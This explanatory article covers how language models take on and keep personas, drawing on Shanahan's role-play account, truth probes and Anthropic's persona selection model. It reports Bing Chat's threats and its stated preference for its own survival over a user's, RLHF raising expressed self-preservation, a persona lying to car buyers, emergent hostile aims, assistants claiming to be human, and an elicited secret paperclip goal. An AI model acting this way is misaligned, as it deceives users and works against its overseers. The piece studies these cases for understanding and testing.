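# Role-play and assigned personas in language models: how context sustains a character and what that does to reliability

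## How a language model comes to speak as someone

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots, tutoring tools, game characters and simulated survey respondents all run on such programs, and nearly all of them write in the voice of a particular character, even if that character is only a polite AI assistant. Researchers call this character the model's persona, which consists of a name, traits, knowledge and a manner. Role-play means producing what a given character would say, whether or not the model holds the character's beliefs.

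A persona can come from instructions, from the conversation so far, or from further training. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), a survey of the field, found that the most common method was to write the character into the prompt, without further training. A few sentences can have such a large effect because of how the model produces a reply.

### One exchange, from raw text to reply

The model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the n tokens so far, called the context. To get a reply, the surrounding software samples, or draws, one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again on the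 longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher values the less probable ones are more likely to be chosen. Even temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable behaviour. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, the same personality questionnaire three times at temperature 0, and all three runs agreed on only about 87% of the questions.

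A language model samples its replies, so any detail of a character that the context leaves open is undetermined until the model generates it. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has to "think of" an object. When the player gives up, the chatbot names one. If the player then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because no object was chosen at the start. Similarly, if nothing in the context settles where an invented persona grew up, her hometown is undetermined until the model samples its name, and another run may produce a different town.

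*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example exchange in which the deployer, whoever has put the model into service, has written a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation that the user normally never sees. The deployer asks for a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. A small piece of code called the chat template joins the instruction and the question into a single string. The string starts with a marker that opens the system's turn, the pirate instruction, and a closing marker. Then it has a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, and another closing marker. It ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The model was trained on many texts in this layout, so it will probably produce an answer and then a closing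 marker, at which point the software stops sampling and shows the user only the answer.

In Lambert's example, the chatbot answers "Oh just 6." and the user asks whether it is sure. The template then rebuilds the whole string, with the pirate instruction, the helicopter question, "Oh just 6.", the follow-up, and a new marker for the assistant to continue from. The model receives its own first answer as text, just as it receives the user's words.

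Formats differ in ways that matter to someone assigning a character. OpenAI's guide for its gpt-oss models tells builders to leave unchanged the line at the top of the system message that identifies the model as ChatGPT. The deployer's character goes into a separate "developer" message, which overrides the user's messages in a conflict but not the system message. The guide also tells builders to drop the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns once it has given its final answer, with an exception for tool calls. So a character detail that the model worked out in its reasoning but left out of its answer is lost by the next turn.

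Length is the other constraint, because every model has a maximum context. When space runs out, the system in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) discards the oldest exchanges but always keeps the system prompt. A character described in that prompt would therefore keep its description throughout a long conversation but lose what it said early on.

### Why the opening lines reach every later word

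The probability of each next token depends on the whole context, so a description at the top is an input to the choice of every token that follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with no system prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of starting its helicopter answer with "Arr", and that the pirate instruction raises this to one in two. If the software draws "Arr", the word joins the context and makes further pirate talk even more probable. The description therefore affects later words both directly and through the earlier words it helped produce.

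A persona can change a model's factual answers as well as its style. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. In the example they print, the answer under a helpful-assistant system prompt was that the landing was real. Under a prompt that said only that the model was a staunch conspiracy theorist, the answer was that the government had faked it. Their rules barred the prompt from stating the character's beliefs about the facts in question or telling the model how to answer, so the models supplied the false claim themselves. The researchers kept only questions on which all three models answered as the persona would, so their collection shows that a bare description can flip a factual answer, but not how often this happens.

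*Persistent Personas?* (2025) treats the reply at round t as depending on the persona text, the current user message and the dialogue history. The persona text stays the same length while the history grows, and much of that history is the model's own writing. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the conversation can extend or overwrite the original characterisation, which is one route to persona drift, the movement away from an intended character.

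Earlier turns can create a character even without a description. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) left the system prompt empty and placed up to 32 first-person biographical question-and-answer pairs before the conversation, without naming their subject. The more pairs they added, the more reliably the model took on that person's identity.

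*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models this as the accumulation of evidence. The odds that the speaker is a given character equal the odds before the conversation began, multiplied by how many times more likely the text so far is if that character is speaking than if someone else is. If the starting odds are 1 to 1,000 and each exchange is twice as likely to come from the character as from anyone else, the odds after five exchanges are 32 to 1,000, a probability of about 3%. After ten exchanges the odds are roughly even, and after fifteen the probability is about 97%. These numbers are illustrative, and in the fitted model additional examples count for progressively less, but behaviour in the experiments followed the same pattern, changing slowly, then suddenly, then levelling off. The exchanges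 in those experiments all gave evidence for the same character, which is rarely true of conversations with real users.

The questionnaire study by Sandhan and colleagues comes closer to a model reading back its own words. When they reworded the answer options between runs and asked each question in isolation, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave matching answers across three runs on about 12% of the questions. When they left its earlier answers in the context, the figure rose to 70%. Keeping those answers also shifted the personality scores, especially in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, where the shift was large. The model therefore answered more consistently, but as a somewhat different character.

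*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), however, examined real conversations and found that models often answered follow-up questions about as well with a reduced history, since many follow-ups contain all the instruction they need. In multi-turn mathematics, removing the model's earlier replies recovered some lost performance. These results concern answer quality, so they probably apply better to a branded help desk than to a character whose biography exists only in what it has said so far. A deployer who suspects that one reply sent a conversation off course can alter that reply, replay the recorded user messages, and compare the results, a method that *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) calls Turn Surgery.

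### Base model, post-training and the default assistant

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, does not behave like a chatbot. Lambert demonstrates this by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, an international convention on plant varieties and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had undergone further training, responded to the same words with two sentences about Bush and stopped.

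A base model can still hold a conversation if someone writes its prompt as a script. Shanahan and colleagues describe a prompt that begins with a preamble announcing a dialogue and briefly describing one of the speakers, followed by some sample lines and a cue for the user. The most plausible continuation is then whatever a person of that description would say next.

Post-training instead trains the role into the network. Lambert divides it into three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model on example requests and responses. Preference fine-tuning pushes it towards responses that people, or models used in their place, rate more highly, and gives it much of its manner. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on problems with checkable answers. The model also has to learn the chat format during post-training. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a small base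 model at first rambles and produces malformed role markers, but after a few hundred training steps it answers concisely and stops.

Training gives a model a default character, the assistant, which appears when nobody has assigned another. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this character as a helpful, honest and harmless interlocutor whose part the model has learned to play, though whether "play" is the right verb is disputed. A deployer's system prompt changes the context but not the trained network, so any assigned persona competes with the default assistant.

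### Looking inside the model, and grading from outside

The network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer for each token it processes. These activations differ when the model speaks as different characters, and researchers can measure the difference with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a network produced two activations per token instead of thousands. The activations average (5, 1) over many replies in a pirate's voice and (1, −2) over the default assistant's replies. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (4, 3), the pirate direction. Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives (0.8, 0.6), the same direction with length 1. If a new reply has activations (3, 1), its projection onto this direction is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0. The average assistant reply projects to −0.4 and the average pirate reply to 4.6, so the new reply is about two thirds of the way to pirate.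 A reply with activations (3.6, 0.2) also projects to 3.0, because projection measures only position along the pirate direction and ignores other differences between replies.

Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, with 1,200 replies per role, and looked for the main dimensions along which the roles' average activations varied. On the strongest dimension, scaled so that the most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1, the default assistant was only 0.03 from one end, near roles such as reviewer and consultant. Ghosts and bards were at the other end. However, character accounts for a modest part of the variation in activations. In ordinary chat replies, the dimensions that separated the roles explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of it.

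A truth probe applies the same idea to statements. This simple classifier learns, from activations, a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements. They score a new statement from the activations at its last token, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. *Social Priors* (2026) also tests affirmative and negated statements separately, in case the probe has merely learned to detect the word "not". Its probe separated true from false perfectly in both groups.

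A probe can separate true from false statements on a test set without tracking truth itself. True statements also tend to be more likely text, so a direction that tracks likelihood would pass many of the same tests. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may track likelihood or coherence, and von Klinski and colleagues found that many existing probes track properties that merely accompany truth in the training data.

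Researchers usually score the text of replies with an LLM judge, a second language model that rates the first one's output against written criteria. Lu and colleagues had theirs classify replies as fully in the role, partly in it while still identifying as an AI, or not in it. Sturgeon and colleagues had theirs give a score from 0 to 100. The judge in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reads the conversation so far plus one new line, and lists the same speaker's earlier lines that clearly conflict with it. Judges are cheap to run and reasonably good. The one in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* agreed with human annotators at least 90% of the time, but it was judging follow-up questions, so that figure is weak evidence that a judge can tell a convincing portrayal of a Victorian from an unconvincing one. Von Klinski and colleagues had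 a person check the judge's work on every question they kept.

### What people rely on a character for

*From Persona to Personalization* (2024), another survey, sorts personas into demographic ones (which include occupations), established characters, and individual profiles built from a user's own data. Asking what someone is relying on is more useful for judging reliability than sorting personas this way.

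When a model plays a named fictional character, such as the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt in *Persistent Personas?*, the user expects persona fidelity, meaning that the voice, the biography and the limits of the character's knowledge should all match the source. The part may require false statements about the real world. But someone who consults a model in the role of a lawyer wants correct law, and the lawyerly manner matters less. Lu and colleagues noticed that models given professional roles typically still identified themselves as AI while offering advice.

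Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents give them demographic profiles. They rely on the answers, taken together, resembling those of the real group, which no single reply can show. A simulated patient or student has to be wrong in a consistent way. For example, a trainee teacher needs a pupil who misunderstands fractions in the same way for the whole lesson, and a model that drops the role and solves the problem spoils the exercise.

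The branded assistant, a company's chatbot with a name and a house tone, mixes persona and factual information the most. Customers rely on it for facts about products and policies, and they are also likely to take its remarks about itself as the company's word. The survey's example of Socrates as a personal philosophy tutor is also mixed, because the student wants an ancient Athenian's voice and, presumably, an accurate account of philosophers who lived long after him.

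A deployer therefore needs to know whether the character holds for as long as real conversations last, whether its factual claims are still sound, and what can be learned from its statements about itself. A persona can succeed on one of these and fail on another. For example, a flat-earther persona that never breaks character is consistent but always wrong about the shape of the Earth. Statements about the self are the hardest to check from the outside. When a customer asks a branded assistant whether it will remember their conversation, the model produces the answer by the same sampling process as any other reply, but whether a record exists depends on software that the model may have no information about.

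## Reading a character's statements as role-play

In their role-play paper, published in *Nature* in November 2023, Shanahan and colleagues proposed reading a chatbot's statements as lines that suit the character it is playing. When a company's chatbot tells a customer that it will remember their conversation, the promise sounds like a report from someone in a position to know. On this account, the model produces it because a friendly assistant would probably say it.

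"Role play with large language models" proposes a way to use ordinary language about chatbots without being misled by it. Words like "knows" and "thinks" are hard to avoid because the technically exact substitutes are clumsy. But people who take these words literally start to expect the software to behave like a person. They can keep using the words without that mistake if they apply them to the character and remember that the machine only produces the character.

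### From the script to the improviser

Shanahan and colleagues start from the dialogue prompt, the script-like text that gets a base model to hold a conversation. They treat its preamble as something like a stage direction. If the preamble describes a courteous librarian and the user asks about a lost book, a model that has generalised well from its training data will continue with a courteous librarian's answer. Predicting text is therefore enough to produce role-play, without anyone building in the character or a wish to play it.

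The novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in the training data also contain a huge number of character types and plots, and the model can draw on any of these when the conversation moves beyond what the preamble covered.

An actor in a scripted play has studied the character beforehand, but a language model has settled on nothing in advance. "Role play with large language models" therefore prefers a comparison with improvised theatre, where a performer may discover that her character has a brother only when somebody on stage mentions him. Even the improviser is playing one person, though, and the model's context usually fits many. The paper therefore describes the model as maintaining a "superposition" of characters, a term borrowed from physics that here means a probability distribution over all the characters consistent with the text so far. Each new line makes some of them less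 likely, so the distribution narrows as the conversation goes on.

They call the system that generates the text the simulator, and each character that appears in the text a simulacrum (plural simulacra). The simulator consists of the base model, the sampling procedure and the user interface. This vocabulary comes from "Simulators", which someone writing as Janus posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2022. Shanahan says in *Large Language Models*, a web page that surveys his own papers, that the role-play account draws heavily on the post.

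A simulacrum can have beliefs, goals and grudges in the sense that Hamlet has them. According to "Role-Play with Large Language Models", the simulator has none, not even simulated ones. The paper accepts that when users coax a chatbot into abuse or threats that its developers tried to prevent, a successful jailbreak shows that the base model can support nasty characters. But it describes the system as "role-play all the way down", with no entity pursuing its own agenda behind the characters and no authentic voice of the base model waiting to come out.

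The argument doesn't fully support that last claim. A program that predicts text well has to store a great deal about the world, and its ability to voice many characters doesn't settle whether some of what it stores works like a belief. The paper leaves open whether characters are explicitly represented inside the network, and describes its aim as developing a useful vocabulary. Asking which character would say something can be a useful way to read transcripts even if truth probes turn out to show that the model has something like beliefs.

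### Two characters and one odd turn

A small calculation shows how the narrowing might go. It is an idealisation, because it pretends that only two characters fit the context. Say they are a patient help-desk assistant, with probability 0.9, and a resentful one, with probability 0.1. Then comes a turn that is eight times likelier in a conversation with the resentful assistant. The rule that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to their experiments, written with probabilities instead of odds, then gives:

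- patient: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- resentful: 0.1 × 8 = 0.8
- new probability of the resentful assistant: 0.8 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.47

A second odd turn of the same kind multiplies the 0.8 by eight again, so the two turns together raise the character's probability from 0.1 to 6.4 / (0.9 + 6.4) ≈ 0.88.

The model's own replies count as turns too. At the earlier point where the resentful assistant has a probability of 0.47, suppose it would open its next reply with a complaint half the time, while the patient one would do so 1% of the time. The chance of a complaint is then 0.53 × 0.01 + 0.47 × 0.5, or about 0.24. If the software draws a complaint, the probability of the resentful assistant rises to about 0.98. If it draws anything else, the probability falls to about 0.31. Two customers could therefore type the same words and end up talking to different characters from then on, only because of the random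 draw.

This example is simplified, since the network contains no list of two characters and nobody can look up the 0.9. The calculation still gives deployers a reason to distrust a single successful test conversation, because the character that appeared was only one draw. Only repeated runs from the same starting text would show which other characters could have appeared.

### A secret that nobody chose

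Suppose the player in the game of twenty questions has narrowed the field to a hamster, a mouse, a sparrow and a frog, and the model gives the two furry animals a combined probability of 0.7. The player asks whether the object has fur. The model answers "yes" with a probability of about 0.7, which would rule out the sparrow and the frog. After a "yes", the player gives up, and the model says it was thinking of a hamster. The player then regenerates that reply, and this time the model says it was thinking of a mouse.

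The change of animal shows that the first reveal did not report an earlier choice. Getting the hamster both times would show much less, since a model might name the hamster on every attempt because nothing else fits the answers, the software runs at temperature 0, or hamsters are a popular answer.

Shanahan and colleagues note that the system could easily get round this by writing its object down in an internal monologue that the player never sees, or by putting it into the visible conversation in coded form. Many models now produce hidden reasoning before they answer and could record the object there, but software that drops old reasoning, as OpenAI's gpt-oss guide advises, could lose it before the player's second question. Someone who needs a stable secret, such as the diagnosis of a simulated patient, would do better to write it into the system prompt.

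*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) describes a protocol for testing whether a model has committed to a word. The model hosts a game of hangman and is told to choose one English word privately and reveal it only if asked. After some letter guesses, the tester asks whether the secret is a particular candidate, and the model may answer only yes or no. The tester can also ask for the word outright. A host with a word in mind would say yes to at most one candidate, and would give that same word when asked to reveal it.

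*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) has a twenty-questions task that looks similar but tests less. The model picks a word from a fixed set and loses as soon as one of its answers logically contradicts the earlier ones. If only one word still fits and the user guesses it, the model loses by saying no. But while two words still fit, it can say yes or no to either without losing. A model that never chose a word could win every game by keeping track of what its answers had ruled out, so a good score would show that the model was consistent, but not whether it had ever chosen a word.

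The same applies to a character's motives. If a user asks an improvised character why she was short with him ten minutes ago, she will give a reason that probably fits everything she has said, but the model may have invented it while generating the answer.

### Three ways for a character to say something false

A person may say something false because they believe it, because they are lying, or because they tend to make things up. Shanahan and colleagues argue that only making things up applies literally to a language model, because an honest mistake requires a belief and a lie requires an intention. But a model can play a character that has beliefs and intentions, so all three can describe what the character says. Shanahan and colleagues think an observer can tell them apart from the outside.

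A model without fine-tuning readily makes things up. If asked for the maiden name of a minor Victorian poet's mother, it will tend to produce a name even if the training data contained no trace of it, because a name is what usually follows such a question. Regenerating the answer ten times may produce several different names. One test for fabrication measures how much the answers vary in meaning rather than wording, so "Her name was Price" and "She was born Price" count as the same answer.

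Their example of a "good faith" error is a model saying that France, who won the football World Cup in 2018, are the reigning champions. The model's training ended before Argentina won in 2022, and it can't access websites or find out the date. A helpful and knowledgeable person would either know the right answer or admit to being out of date. The model is playing such a person from the standpoint of 2018, when the answer was correct. Because the wrong information is in the network itself, regenerating the answer should repeatedly give France. Little variation among the answers therefore suggests an honest mistake by the character.

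Regenerated answers can also vary little when a character is lying, so the paper adds a comparison between listeners. Its example is a base model prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth by misleading buyers. Buyer A knows the car's mileage but not its age, buyer B knows its age but not its mileage, and both reveal this while negotiating. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car is nine years old and has done 120,000 miles. A competent swindler tells buyer A that it is four years old and has done 120,000 miles, and tells buyer B that it is nine years old and has done 40,000 miles. Each story can stay the same however often the answers are regenerated within its own conversation. But a tester who plays buyer A in one conversation and buyer B in another will get two ages and two mileages for the same car. This exposes the deception, which depends on fitting the story to what each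 buyer knows.

### Where these tests can mislead

The paper argues for these tests from first principles and reports no trial of them on a real model. Anyone using them should expect several kinds of wrong answer.

Resampling is informative only at higher temperatures, because at temperature 0 an invented answer will come out almost the same every time. Even at higher temperatures, one invented answer may be much more likely than the others. If the context doesn't specify where an English character grew up, nine runs out of ten might produce "London", and the tester would take this for settled knowledge. Post-training could make this worse if it makes answers more uniform without making them better founded.

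To test whether the model made up a name, a tester has to resample from the point just before the name first appeared. Once a made-up name is in the conversation, the model tends to repeat it, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did with its questionnaire answers. If the tester instead asks for the name again five turns later, the repeated answer will make an invention look like an honest mistake.

A large spread in the answers doesn't prove that the model made them up either. Some questions have many right answers, and sources disagree on others. If the training data contains three estimates of the dead in a medieval battle, the model may give each of them some of the time without inventing any.

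Comparing what a character tells different listeners can suggest deception where there is none. Its answers may differ because the tester worded the question differently, or because the character agrees with whoever it is talking to, which is a serious fault but doesn't require a plan to deceive. The comparison can also miss a liar who tells everyone the same lie. A car dealer who claims that every car had one careful owner would pass the test unless the tester knew the car's history.

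An assigned persona produces a case that falls between the paper's categories. The staunch conspiracy theorist that von Klinski and colleagues used will say that the Moon landing was faked. It would probably say so on most attempts and to most listeners, so both tests would class the answer as an honest mistake, which it is for the character. But the same model answers correctly under a helpful-assistant prompt, whereas the model in the football example would name France under any prompt that didn't supply the result. A deployer who wants to know where an error comes from should therefore ask the model the same question without the persona. This comparison is easy to run and, for someone assigning characters, probably more useful than either of the paper's tests.

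### Bing Chat and the wish to survive

In February 2023 Microsoft built a version of GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. Users soon reported that the chatbot had threatened them with blackmail, said it was in love with them, or expressed despair about its existence. It reportedly told one user, Marvin von Hagen, that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own, and that it hoped never to face such a dilemma.

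Shanahan and colleagues attribute these outbursts to the characters available in the training data. Most of the speakers who say "I" in that data are humans, who have bodies and finite lives and talk about death accordingly. Science fiction adds the machine that turns on people to protect itself, as in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. For the declarations of love, the researchers point to the love triangle, a plot that includes the role of a rejected lover. By the calculation above, a user who interrogates a chatbot about its fears is writing turns that are far more likely in a story about a trapped AI than in the records of a search engine, and each reply in the same vein adds to the evidence for that story.

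This explanation came after the event, and it is loose enough to fit almost any outburst, since the internet contains a character to match most of them. Someone with access to the system could still have tested it. If the chatbot was improvising, regenerating the last reply before the first threat should sometimes have produced an ordinary answer, and deleting the user's provocations should have made threats rarer. The authors didn't run these tests and relied on published accounts of the conversations. They do make a good case that the transcripts are poor evidence of a mind in distress, because one would expect similar text without any such mind. They also worry that a vulnerable user who comes to see human desires and feelings in the chatbot is open to emotional manipulation.

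A character that wants to survive also needs some idea of what it is. The authors list several things that a chatbot might play at preserving:

- the hardware it runs on
- the computing process that serves all its current users
- the single instance that is talking to this user
- a saved copy of that instance's state, for someone to restart later

As the conversation proceeds, the character's remarks rule out some possibilities for what it takes itself to be, just as answers rule out objects in twenty questions. The possibilities that remain could affect how the character acts. A character trying to save its conversation might only plead with the user to keep the window open, while one that identified with its saved state would have a reason to copy files.

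"Role play with large language models" warns that the word "role-play" should not reassure anyone much, because a model that can send email, post on social media or use a bank account produces real effects when it plays a part. Someone who had sent money to a real account would find little consolation in learning that the agent responsible was only playing a role. An agent that plays a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a person under serious threat. Role-play explains why the character acts as it does, but it does not reduce the damage. A deployer should therefore decide what a persona is allowed to do based on the worst thing a character in its position might plausibly do, even if the intended character is gentle.

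### What Shanahan has changed since

Shanahan's later papers mostly keep the picture of many possible characters, but they distinguish less sharply between playing at something and really doing it. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) considered an assistant that makes plans for a user, then sends emails and buys things. In that narrow setting, he wrote, "there is little to distinguish role play from authenticity", because the emails and purchases are real. He did not extend this to desires. He thought an agent that professes a wish to survive is still only playing, since it has no body, personal history or autobiographical memory. But he allowed that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might one day make talk of real needs more appropriate.

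Shanahan's earlier writing had led some readers to think he was dismissing chatbots as mere next-word predictors. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejected that reading and regretted some of his own phrasing. By saying that a language model has no beliefs, he meant that the word "belief" doesn't always suit a model's statements, even where it would suit the same statements from a person. For example, a person who says a pot is full of water can go and look, then change what she says. A chatbot that only exchanges text can't do this. A system with cameras, web access or a robot body can check more things and adjust its statements, so the word "belief" needs fewer caveats when applied to it.

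With a search tool, the model in the football example could look up the champions and correct itself, so its answer would depend on something outside the text. A persona that can look up the company's returns policy is better placed to answer correctly than one that can only say what a helpful employee would say about returns, even if both answer in the same voice.

Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, kept the idea of a distribution over characters and found that what a chatbot's "I" could refer to shifts with context. If a chatbot says that it is still learning and that this conversation will help it improve, "I" has to refer to something larger than the conversation, since any such training would come too late to affect the conversation itself. If it explains that it was speaking figuratively when it said it was happy, "I" refers to the speaker in this conversation.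 Shanahan concluded that nothing enduring underlies these uses. He discussed only systems like those of early 2024, without hidden reasoning, tools or memory between conversations, so his conclusion may not apply to products that have all three.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) accepts that the model is only a simulation engine with no mind of its own, but argues that the character has one. On this view, a character is real if we can't predict the conversation efficiently and accurately without describing the character's mental states. It wouldn't matter whether one model or several produced the replies, because the character's continuity lies in the conversation.

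The game of twenty questions helps show how far this criterion applies. "He is a bad-tempered pirate" predicts a character's next reply well, even if someone regenerates that reply. But if the character is playing the game, "He is thinking of a hamster" fails once a regenerated reply gives the answer as a mouse. So by the paper's standard, a character could have the traits established by the context without having the private thoughts it claims. Someone deciding whether to rely on a character's statements can use the same distinction without deciding whether the character has a mind.

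### The limit the authors admit

Shanahan and colleagues say they built their account for base models. They write that the effect of fine-tuning on the role-play metaphor is unclear, and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down. This seems plausible because a base model has no default character, whereas a post-trained model tends to produce the default assistant whatever the prompt contains. Fine-tuning also complicates their best-known example, Bing Chat, which was a commercial product, since companies usually shape such products by fine-tuning as well as by prompting.

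Shanahan and his coauthors nevertheless think the metaphor remains useful for fine-tuned models, and they cite an experiment by Perez and colleagues in support. It found that some forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback made models express a desire for self-preservation more often. They think taking that desire literally is no less a mistake with a fine-tuned model than with a base model. But the finding is also awkward for them, because if training can strengthen a professed desire across many conversations, the desire is no longer just a product of one context. In 2025 Shanahan still described the helpful assistant as the default among a vast variety of characters, but he didn't argue for extending the role-play account to it. The persona selection model is a more recent attempt to make that extension.

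## Whether the trained assistant is also a played character

Most people who use a chatbot are talking to a post-trained assistant, so it matters to them whether the role-play account still applies after post-training. If the assistant is one more character, a customer who asks about returns gets what a helpful employee would probably say. If training has given the system stable dispositions of its own, the customer has more reason to take its statements at face value. Researchers and philosophers disagree about which account is closer to the truth, and partly about what evidence would settle the question.

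### One character selected from many

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, extend the role-play account to trained assistants. They claim that a network learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, when it learns to predict text, and that post-training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They credit the idea to Shanahan and colleagues, among others.

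Marks and colleagues illustrate what pre-training teaches with a short story written by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been pursuing the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the network needs some model of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues think the network uses the same ability to write the Assistant's responses, so they discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals as they would David's.

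One can picture post-training as changing the odds a character starts with. In the earlier example, a resentful help-desk assistant began with a probability of 0.1, and two odd turns raised it to 0.88. Suppose post-training had cut that starting probability to one in a million. If each such turn still multiplied the odds by eight, it would take seven in a row to make the resentful character more likely than not. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of this picture, in which training only supplies evidence about who is speaking, and think it is somewhat stronger than the research supports.

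Someone who accepts persona selection should expect the assistant to behave in a new situation as a person with its known traits would. This expectation can be wrong, but it is more useful for predicting the assistant's behavior than knowing only that the system predicts text.

### The evidence for selection

Persona selection predicts that training a network to give a certain answer to a prompt will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer that way. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code also makes it express hostile aims in unrelated conversations, since a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The wider hostility disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach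 the child to bully. A simpler explanation, also consistent with this result, is that the network may have learned to write insecure code only when asked, so the training would have little effect on its answers to other prompts.

An experiment by Berglund and colleagues, which the post cites, is harder to explain that way. They trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. No training example showed Pangolin answering in German, but the model did so when told to respond as Pangolin, so the description had changed how it played the character.

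Some of the behavioural evidence comes from assistants describing themselves as human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Developers have no obvious reason to train for this, but it would make sense if the network fills in the Assistant's character from the people in its training data. A company's branded assistant is therefore likely to claim occasionally that it has visited the shop or tried the product.

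The researchers also started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with making paperclips, the stock example of a goal that leads an AI to disaster. Nothing in Claude's training would plausibly reward that goal, and the researchers' opening called for a secret. The result is therefore evidence about where the network finds material when it has to invent a goal, and very weak evidence that the Assistant already had this one.

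Other evidence comes from models' internal activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks these activations into components, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version, which suggests that most of the concepts survive post-training. Wang and colleagues found a component in GPT-4o that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Emergent misalignment increased when they strengthened this component and decreased when they weakened it. Marks and colleagues also cite the main role dimension that Lu and colleagues measured. The same dimension exists in base models, where its assistant-like end seems to represent helpful human characters. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may recognise concepts inherited from ordinary text more easily than those learned in post-training,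 which would bias the search towards their account.

Assistants also behave in ways that no plausible person would. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was playing a character with two conflicting traits, a habit of saying no to simple arithmetic questions and a good knowledge of arithmetic. They attribute miscounted letters in "strawberry" to the network's own limits, since an author can't make a character cleverer than the author is. Only text that served some purpose other than portraying the character would count against their account.

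This explanation is convincing for counting letters, because a network that can't count can't accurately portray someone who can. But almost any strange output could be called a failed portrayal, so behaviour alone will rarely refute persona selection. Users can also infer less from a competent manner, since an assistant that writes like a careful accountant may still make errors that an accountant wouldn't.

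A prediction about confidentiality would be easier to test. If a company fine-tunes its assistant to keep its system prompt private by falsely denying that it knows of one, the assistant should become more willing to lie about other things. Training it to say that it can't discuss the prompt should not have this effect. Marks and colleagues recommend the honest answer for this reason but report no experiment comparing the two.

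### What might lie outside the character

In a shorter summary, Anthropic's *The persona selection model* expresses confidence that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence that it fully explains their behavior or will remain an accurate account. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and more training gives the network more chances to learn something that isn't a character. Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful over that year, but this was only an impression.

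The network and the Assistant character could be related in several ways. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, the network has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the "operating system" view, the network runs a neutral simulation, and any goals belong to the character inside it. On the "router" view, which falls between these two, a simple mechanism switches between characters in a way that serves some goal, even if none of the characters has that goal.

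Their example of a router involves Alice, a character who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the network to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, no character is lying, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the user is still misled. An examiner who looked only for dishonest traits in the character might find nothing wrong.

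A coin-flip experiment gives some evidence that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. The researchers wrote a user message that promised a probability question about dice if the coin landed heads and a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. They cut the message off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. They then paired each of five tasks that Claude prefers with each of five that it avoids, and tested every pair with heads and tails assigned both ways, for 50 versions in total. The post-trained model strongly favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

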